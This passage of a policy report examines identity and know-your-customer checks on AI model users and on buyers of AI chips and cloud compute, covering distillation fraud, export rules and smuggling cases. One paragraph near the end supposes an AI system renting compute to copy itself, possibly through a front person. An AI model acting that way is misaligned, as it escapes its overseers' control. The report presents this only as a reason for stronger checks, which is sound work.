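The FBI also suggests requiring a US passport and using E-Verify, a government service that compares a new employee's details with official records. Like other issuer checks, E-Verify would have confirmed Vong's identity, and probably many of the stolen identities too. The FBI therefore recommends repeating identity checks throughout employment, which it calls "identity in depth". If a manager had compared the employee's face with the passport photograph on a monthly video call, Vong's arrangement would have been much harder to keep up.

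### Identity checks on people who use AI models

AI companies have only recently begun asking users for documents, mainly because the strongest models can help with harmful work, such as attacking computer systems, as well as with defending against it. Some companies also refuse to serve certain countries.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began requiring a government identity document and a live selfie from some consumer accounts in April 2026, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. A vendor called Persona runs the entire check, according to ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona*. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* reports that the requirement applies to "a few use cases" and that users may be asked to verify when they use certain capabilities or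 during a routine integrity check.

Checking only some users makes commercial sense. It spares most customers the trouble, and if the triggers work well, impostors make up a larger share of the people asked for a document than of users overall, which makes a strict cut-off easier to justify. But anyone who avoids the triggers goes unchecked.

Anthropic's *Identity verification* rules out photocopies, screenshots, scans and photographs of photographs, which are the easiest presentation attacks. It also rules out mobile driving licences. This is sensible for a check that works from photographs, because only the issuer's digital signature makes a mobile licence hard to fake, and a photograph can't be used to check that signature. However, it leaves Anthropic relying on how a card looks.

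OpenAI uses identity checks to decide who gets more help from its models. In April 2026 it released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that is more permissive for vetted users doing defensive security work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

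The programme, now called Daybreak Access, has several tiers. Individuals' eligibility depends on their identity verification and on hardware security keys, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*. A hardware key, a small device that holds a secret needed to log in, protects against a criminal who steals an approved user's password. It offers less protection against an approved user who logs in on a criminal's behalf, as Vong did for his partner.

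Anthropic described a similar arrangement for biology in May 2025, when it introduced stricter filters against help with biological weapons and allowed exemptions for vetted customers with legitimate scientific work.

Both kinds of programme can check an applicant's identity more easily than his intentions. A passport doesn't show whether he will defend networks or attack them, which is what the company wants to know. His employer or university could confirm his job, which would be an issuer check on a more relevant claim. Independent researchers have nobody to confirm theirs, so a programme that relied on employers would exclude some of the people who find security flaws.

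### Twenty-four thousand false accounts

The accounts' behaviour revealed the largest published case of false accounts at an AI company. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

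Anthropic does not sell access in China, so the companies went through services that resell access from large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated requests from other customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

The total averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks, so a single account might not stand out. Across accounts, however, Anthropic found near-identical prompts arriving tens of thousands of times, shared payment methods and synchronised timing. It then traced the traffic to particular companies through internet addresses and technical details of the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

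In this announcement, Anthropic names accounts for education, security research and start-ups as the routes that fraudsters exploited most, and says it has tightened verification for them. It does not describe any forged documents, and its passport and selfie check began two months later. All three kinds of account depend on a claim about the applicant's status. A student card or company certificate can support that claim, but both are cheap to forge. A university could instead confirm a student through its login system.

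If every account used for the copying had required a document check, forging documents for all 24,000 would have cost about $2.6 million, or 16 cents per exchange, at the earlier estimate of $109 per accepted forgery for a weaker product. At $1,705 per accepted forgery for the strictest product, it would have cost about $41 million.

The companies could have cut that cost by using fewer accounts more heavily. Moonshot's campaign used only hundreds of accounts. With 500 accounts, even the strictest check would have added about $850,000, or 25 cents per exchange. But each account would have averaged 6,800 exchanges, which is much easier to notice. So the document check would have made monitoring more effective even if it had stopped nobody.

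This is Anthropic's account of its competitors, and the company uses it to argue for export controls. The three companies had not responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions too, which supports Anthropic's account but comes from another competitor. The 24,000 accounts are only those Anthropic found, so the number would rise if detection improved, as would the fraud vendors' figures.

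### Who owns the customer

In September 2025 Anthropic also barred companies controlled by owners in places it does not serve, including any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by businesses headquartered there. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore is therefore ineligible, even if its documents are genuine.

Applying the rule takes the same kind of work a bank does to identify beneficial owners, and the result can depend on how the checker calculates ownership. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of the customer. Multiplying the stakes gives 36%, which is under half. But the Chinese company can control the customer's decisions because it has a majority at each step, and a check that only multiplied the stakes would miss that control.

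The reselling networks avoid the rule more simply. Anthropic's customer is the reseller, whose owners may be acceptable even if the people who send the prompts are not. An AI company could require resellers to identify their users, but it would be relying on them to do checks that reduce their profits.

Even a direct customer's answer can be hard to confirm. If a company formed in the United States names an American as its owner, the AI company may have no official record to check the name against, because FinCEN's ownership database is confidential and companies formed in the United States are now exempt from reporting to it.

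## Checks on buyers of AI chips and cloud computing

An AI company can close the account of a customer who used a false identity, but a chip seller usually can't recover chips already shipped abroad or control what their new owner does with them. Governments therefore want to know who is buying computing power in bulk before sellers hand it over.

One reason to check buyers is to enforce export controls. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the specialised chips that train and run AI models, to slow the development of advanced AI there. Another reason is to oversee the people who build powerful models. Training the most capable ones takes so much computing power that the supplier may be the first outsider able to notice it.

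Renting weakened the export controls because it let Chinese companies use chips over the internet that they could not legally import. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, concluded that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity remotely. It repeated this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

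### A proposal borrowed from banking

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) was the first full plan for checking compute providers' customers, though Microsoft had already called for something similar. Under the plan, the US government would require providers to run KYC checks on the few customers who use enough computing power to train a leading model.

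Egan and Heim proposed deciding which customers to check by the total number of calculations they use. Providers bill by the hour for each chip, so they can work out the total without seeing a customer's code or data. Egan and Heim suggested a starting threshold equal to the amount that developers had used to train models such as GPT-4, whose training cost an estimated $50 million.

Suppose the threshold is 2 × 10^25 calculations, close to published estimates for GPT-4. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 10^15 calculations a second. A customer running 10,000 of them at full speed would cross the threshold in about 23 days, while a customer running 32 would take about 20 years. Because of such differences, Egan and Heim expected most customers to fall far below the threshold or far above it. They suggested that providers set warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, which the larger customer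 would reach on about days 12 and 19. A customer who reached the threshold without completing the check would lose access.

A fixed threshold soon goes out of date. Egan and Heim expected the computing power used in training to double every six to 12 months. At that pace, leading models would need eight to 64 times as much after three years, and a threshold set for GPT-4 would catch many ordinary projects. They wanted government and industry to review the threshold regularly. The total computing power a developer uses also overstates the size of the model, because repeated refinement may bring the total to two to four times what the training itself requires.

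Above the threshold, the provider would identify the company, its directors and its beneficial owners, and verify the details against government registries. It would ask what the computing power was for and look into anyone the customer sublet it to. It would keep records of the access it granted or refused, and report to the government any customer that matched a "high-risk" profile. Suggested signs of high risk include unclear funding, close ties to a country of concern, large flows of data to or from such a country, and a request for far more computing power than a leading model needs.

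A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme. Egan and Heim thought the unit could investigate companies and make spot checks because so few customers would fall under the scheme. They cited banking as a warning about weak enforcement. US regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985.

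The plan is weakest on verifying what an AI developer is doing. A provider can record the customer's stated purpose but can't easily check it, because training a model and running a finished one both use many chips. Some providers also sell "confidential" computing, which technically prevents them from seeing a customer's data. Egan and Heim suggested starting with the type of cluster a customer orders and how its chips are connected, which tend to differ between training and other uses. They also mentioned "proof of training", then only a concept, which would let a developer account for its use of computing power without revealing the model.

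The plan relied partly on ownership reports, which FinCEN was about to start collecting, to identify who was behind shell companies. The Treasury has since exempted companies formed in the United States from filing these reports.

### The proposed rule on foreign cloud customers

The Bureau of Industry and Security published a proposal in January 2024, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It would make US cloud providers and their foreign resellers verify the identities of foreign customers and those customers' beneficial owners, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* (2024). Providers would also have to report any transaction that they knew could result in a foreign person training a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains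 that knowledge under the proposal includes awareness of a high probability, which the government can infer from wilful blindness.

Egan and Heim would have checked a handful of very large customers, American or foreign. BIS proposed to check only foreign customers, of every size, so a foreign group could avoid the check by renting through an American front company.

AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, listed the proposal as not finalised in March 2025 (*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*), and no final version seems to have followed. The proposal was based on two executive orders. President Trump revoked one of them, the 2023 order on AI, in January 2025, and the duty to report AI training came from that order. The other, which he signed in January 2021, concerns foreign use of US cloud services for cyberattacks and could still support the identity check.

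### What the export rules require now

The rules are stricter for chip sales. A seller needs a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any company headquartered in Macau or in one of the more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The requirement also covers any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places, such as a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. BIS introduced the requirement in November 2023, according to *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*. In 2026 it confirmed that the requirement still applied, and lawyers responded by advising exporters to trace customers' ultimate beneficial owners, as in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

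Policy on other sales has changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created a worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration declined to enforce it from May 2025. In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required US approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

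The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed US policy on exporting some chips to China. Officials now consider licence applications for those chips case by case, instead of presuming they will refuse them. One condition is that the recipient runs "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026). The United States therefore relies on buyers in China to decide who is unauthorised and to turn away their own customers.

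The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and closes much of the rental gap. Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the aim as preventing companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the restrictions on shipping chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out how it works:

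- An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or an embargoed country.
- Data centres that share their work over a network count as one.
- The rule also covers chips already in place if the operator later starts serving such customers above the threshold.
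- Operators that were already doing so have 90 days, which run out on 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.
- Exports of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States.

An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. That is a lot of chips for a single start-up but few for a modern data centre.

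CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) quotes the rule as requiring data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence on their customers", including checks on direct and indirect ownership. But the licence requirement depends on what the exporter knows. A seller who receives convincing forged documents and ignores no warning signs may not know that the chips are being diverted. Better forgeries could therefore help the buyer and also protect a careless seller from prosecution.

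The exemption for American buyers also gives other buyers a reason to forge proof of a US headquarters. A front company inside the United States would not need to forge anything, because a domestic sale requires no export licence.

### Chips that left by another door

Criminal cases show how buyers have evaded these checks. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the same route in four prosecutions. A front company buys the hardware legally from a US supplier, the shipping documents name a false recipient, and a middleman in Southeast Asia sends the goods on to China. Most of the details below are allegations that prosecutors have yet to prove.

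In a case in Tampa, the buyer on paper was Janford Realtor. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors found Janford had never completed a property deal. Its company papers could still have been genuine. A supplier would have had reason for doubt if it had asked why an estate agent wanted AI chips, or asked for the address of the building where they would run.

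The owner of a technology company near Los Angeles is charged with smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China. Prosecutors allege that he used false paperwork and shipped through third countries, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). EconoTimes also describes a Los Angeles case in which shipments were labelled for Malaysia or Singapore. Exports to those countries did not need a licence at the time, and the papers appeared valid when the goods left. A customs officer who checked the papers for forgery would have found little wrong, because the lie was about where the servers would go next.

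The largest case involves servers made by the US company Super Micro Computer. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports that prosecutors charged three men in March 2026 with helping to send at least $2.5 billion worth of equipment to China. EconoTimes reports that Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers during an inspection in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that the inspectors saw non-working dummies and that the real servers had already gone to China.

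The evidence also includes a recording from 18 December 2025, the day before a Commerce Department inspection. According to the indictment, it captured the Taiwanese broker Willy Sun and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers from one machine to another. Sun then allegedly posed as an assistant at the buyer's law firm and answered the inspectors' questions. In November 2026 he agreed to plead guilty to four counts. A co-founder of Super Micro has pleaded not guilty, and a third man is at large. Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

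A serial-number sticker is in effect another supporting document, and these stickers were easier to fake than a payslip. An inspector can instead choose servers at random and have each one run a demanding task that only a working chip of the right kind could finish in time. If 10% of the 2,107 machines were dummies, testing 30 would have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

Electricity use would have been even harder to fake. If each server held eight high-end chips and drew 10 kilowatts, the whole group would draw about 21 megawatts when busy. Dummy servers use almost no power, so the electricity company could have told them from real ones without entering the building.

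In a similar case, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people in August 2026 and alleged that 74 of 130 servers had entered China. US officials have reportedly found gaps in Nvidia's due diligence (Dent, 2026, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*). CyberScoop cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and the company Megaspeed, some of whose chips may have reached China. House Democrats are seeking records of a related investigation in Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

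These cases show that getting past the checks once can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars, enough to pay for a warehouse, dummy servers and someone to pose as the lawyer's assistant. They can't show how often checks on chip buyers fail, for the same reason that the ABN AMRO trial couldn't show this for bank accounts.

### Two customers compared

A bank has to judge thousands of applicants who each bring in a little money, whereas a seller of AI chips in bulk has a few customers who each bring in a great deal. Those customers also need land, cooling and a grid connection before they can use the chips. Small rentals of cloud computing are much more like bank accounts, with many customers who each bring in little money.

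One invented customer, a Malaysian data-centre company, orders 10,000 chips at $30,000 each, or $300 million in all. Another, a start-up, signs up on a cloud provider's website and rents 32 chips at $3 an hour each, or about $69,000 a month. The table lists the check that would come closest to settling each of the four questions that banks use documents to answer.

| Question | Buyer of 10,000 chips | Renter of 32 chips |
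|---|---|---|
| Did the named authority issue the documents? | The seller obtains the company's records and permits directly from the authorities | Software reads the chip in the director's passport and queries the company register |
| Are the contents true? | Engineers visit the site, and the electricity company confirms the size of the connection | A bank confirms that the payment account is in the company's name |
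| Do they belong to the person presenting them? | The seller calls the company on a number it found independently and meets the directors | Software compares a selfie with the photograph from the passport chip |
| Who really controls the company and the chips? | The seller traces the owners and the source of the money, then tests the chips and audits their users after delivery | No sign-up check settles this; the provider has to watch how the account behaves |

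### The buyer of 10,000 chips

If the seller spends $200,000 on investigators, engineers and flights, that is less than 0.1% of the $300 million order, so cost is no excuse for relying on scanned certificates. A shell company with no real business will also struggle to explain where it got $300 million, which is why Egan and Heim's list treats unclear funding as a warning sign.

The building that would house the chips is just as informative. Ten thousand chips would fill 1,250 eight-chip servers and draw about 12.5 megawatts before cooling. Egan and Heim treat 10 megawatts as enough for a large training run, and estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed that capacity. That is few enough for a seller to keep a file on each. A forged letter from the electricity company would not help the buyer if the seller phoned the company to check.

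A visit before delivery shows only that the buyer could house the chips. The Super Micro case is a reason for inspectors to return after delivery, at short notice, and run tasks on a random sample of the machines. Malaysia now requires an export licence, so officials could make such visits a condition of the sale.

It is hard to determine who controls the chips even when every chip is where it should be. The operator could reach the new rule's threshold by renting 760 of its 10,000 chips, under 8% of its capacity, to a Chinese company. The rental would not change the electricity meter reading, which shows whether the chips are running but not who is using them. An auditor would need the operator's customer records and bills, and would then have to establish who owns or controls each customer.

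A dishonest buyer can avoid close checks by splitting the order. Twenty companies that each buy 500 chips from different resellers will get much lighter checks than one company that buys 10,000 from the manufacturer. To counter this, the manufacturer could require resellers to report each chip's final location by serial number, then inspect a random sample at the reported locations. A reseller that lied would risk losing its supply. For a company that depends on scarce chips, that is a stronger threat than a fine.

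### The customer renting by the hour

A cloud provider can't send engineers to visit someone who is renting 32 chips this afternoon. It can run the issuer checks described earlier, but a front person with a small, properly registered company would pass them.

A group that wanted the equivalent of 10,000 chips would need 313 such accounts. If each front person cost $10,000, about what a money mule was worth to a gang in Florêncio and Herley's example, the accounts would cost $3.1 million. That is little more than four days' rent for the 10,000 chips, at $720,000 a day. Neither documents nor front persons cost enough to deter a customer with that much money.

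Splitting the order makes the chips less useful for training a large model, though, because developers want thousands of chips with fast connections between them. The 313 separate clusters, perhaps in different buildings, would still work well for running a finished model or for hundreds of small experiments. A threshold is therefore better at revealing who trains the largest models than at enforcing export controls, which also aim to limit access to computing power for other uses.

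Small customers also matter under the new US rule. Its limit appears to apply to the combined use of all customers from the listed countries, so 24 customers renting 32 chips each would exceed it. To calculate the total, an operator needs to know where each customer, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters. A Chinese company that rents through a front company abroad would be missing from the total.

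Egan and Heim compare split orders with "structuring" in banking, where customers broke up cash transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit. The provider's best defence is to compare accounts, as Anthropic did when it found shared payment methods and synchronised timing. But a customer could still rent from several companies. If it used 40% of the threshold at each of three providers, it would exceed the threshold by a fifth without triggering the first warning at any of them.

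Providers could share information to detect a customer who splits its computing among them, but US competition law may restrict what rivals tell each other. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest. The method finds only exact matches, so it would miss a customer using a different front company at each provider unless the lists included something harder to change, such as the beneficial owner's passport number or the account that pays the bills.

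They also give a reason for checking renters that has no counterpart in banking rules. An AI system might try to rent computing power, for instance to run more copies of itself, so they want providers to establish that a legal entity stands behind each account. A company certificate is poor evidence of that, because an AI system with image tools can forge one. Checking the certificate with its issuer, and running a face match and liveness check on a director, would give better evidence. An AI system could still hire a front person, as the North Korean IT workers did.

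### Cost, privacy and business moving abroad

The cost objection is much stronger against checking every customer than against checking only the largest. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022, but argue that their scheme would affect only a few customers of a few rich companies. At $200,000 each, full investigations would cost $10 million for 50 customers and $2 billion for 10,000. A student who rents one chip for ten hours pays about $30, so even a cheap identity check could take most of the provider's profit.

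In *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the technology think tank ITIF supports the government's goal of keeping foreign attackers off US cloud services but argues that several deficiencies would make the proposed measures for cloud customers ineffective. The evidence on front persons supports ITIF's doubts about how many attackers an identity check would stop. Egan and Heim propose a tiered system, with light checks for every cloud customer and full investigations only above the threshold. The light checks would deter few determined groups but would give investigators a record to start from.

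AI developers worry about the privacy of their models and data. Egan and Heim rely on billing information, which addresses most of that concern because providers already have it, but the provider then learns little about what the customer is doing. The people behind the companies have a different privacy concern, because the proposed records include every beneficial owner's home address, date and place of birth and government identification number. These details would be valuable to the kind of thief who opened accounts at ABN AMRO. A provider could reduce the risk by recording that an issuer had confirmed the details and not keeping copies of the documents.

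The argument about business moving abroad is harder to settle. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese cloud customers partly because it could push them towards foreign providers and Chinese chips, where the United States could not monitor them. They thought renting out chips gave the United States better control than selling them, since a provider can see how much a customer uses and shut off access at any time. They conceded that even KYC checks could drive customers who value privacy to countries with lighter rules if the United States acted alone. They therefore wanted an international body for compute modelled on the FATF.

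BIS has since tried to remove the advantage of moving by applying the control to the chips themselves. The rule covers any data centre in Malaysia that uses American chips, whoever owns it. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) predicts that the rule will hurt Chinese companies that train their models in Malaysian and Thai data centres. They could switch to Chinese chips, which American rules on customers don't cover, or hide their involvement by using companies from countries that the rule does not list.

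Companies that believed they were following the rules now face uncertainty, because BIS has made statements about the legality of past remote-access arrangements that Morrison Foerster calls "contestable". The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and the firm expects the 12 million threshold to be one of the main points of dispute. A lower threshold would bring in more small customers, whom operators can check only by the methods that banks use, while a higher one would let Chinese companies rent more computing power without a licence.
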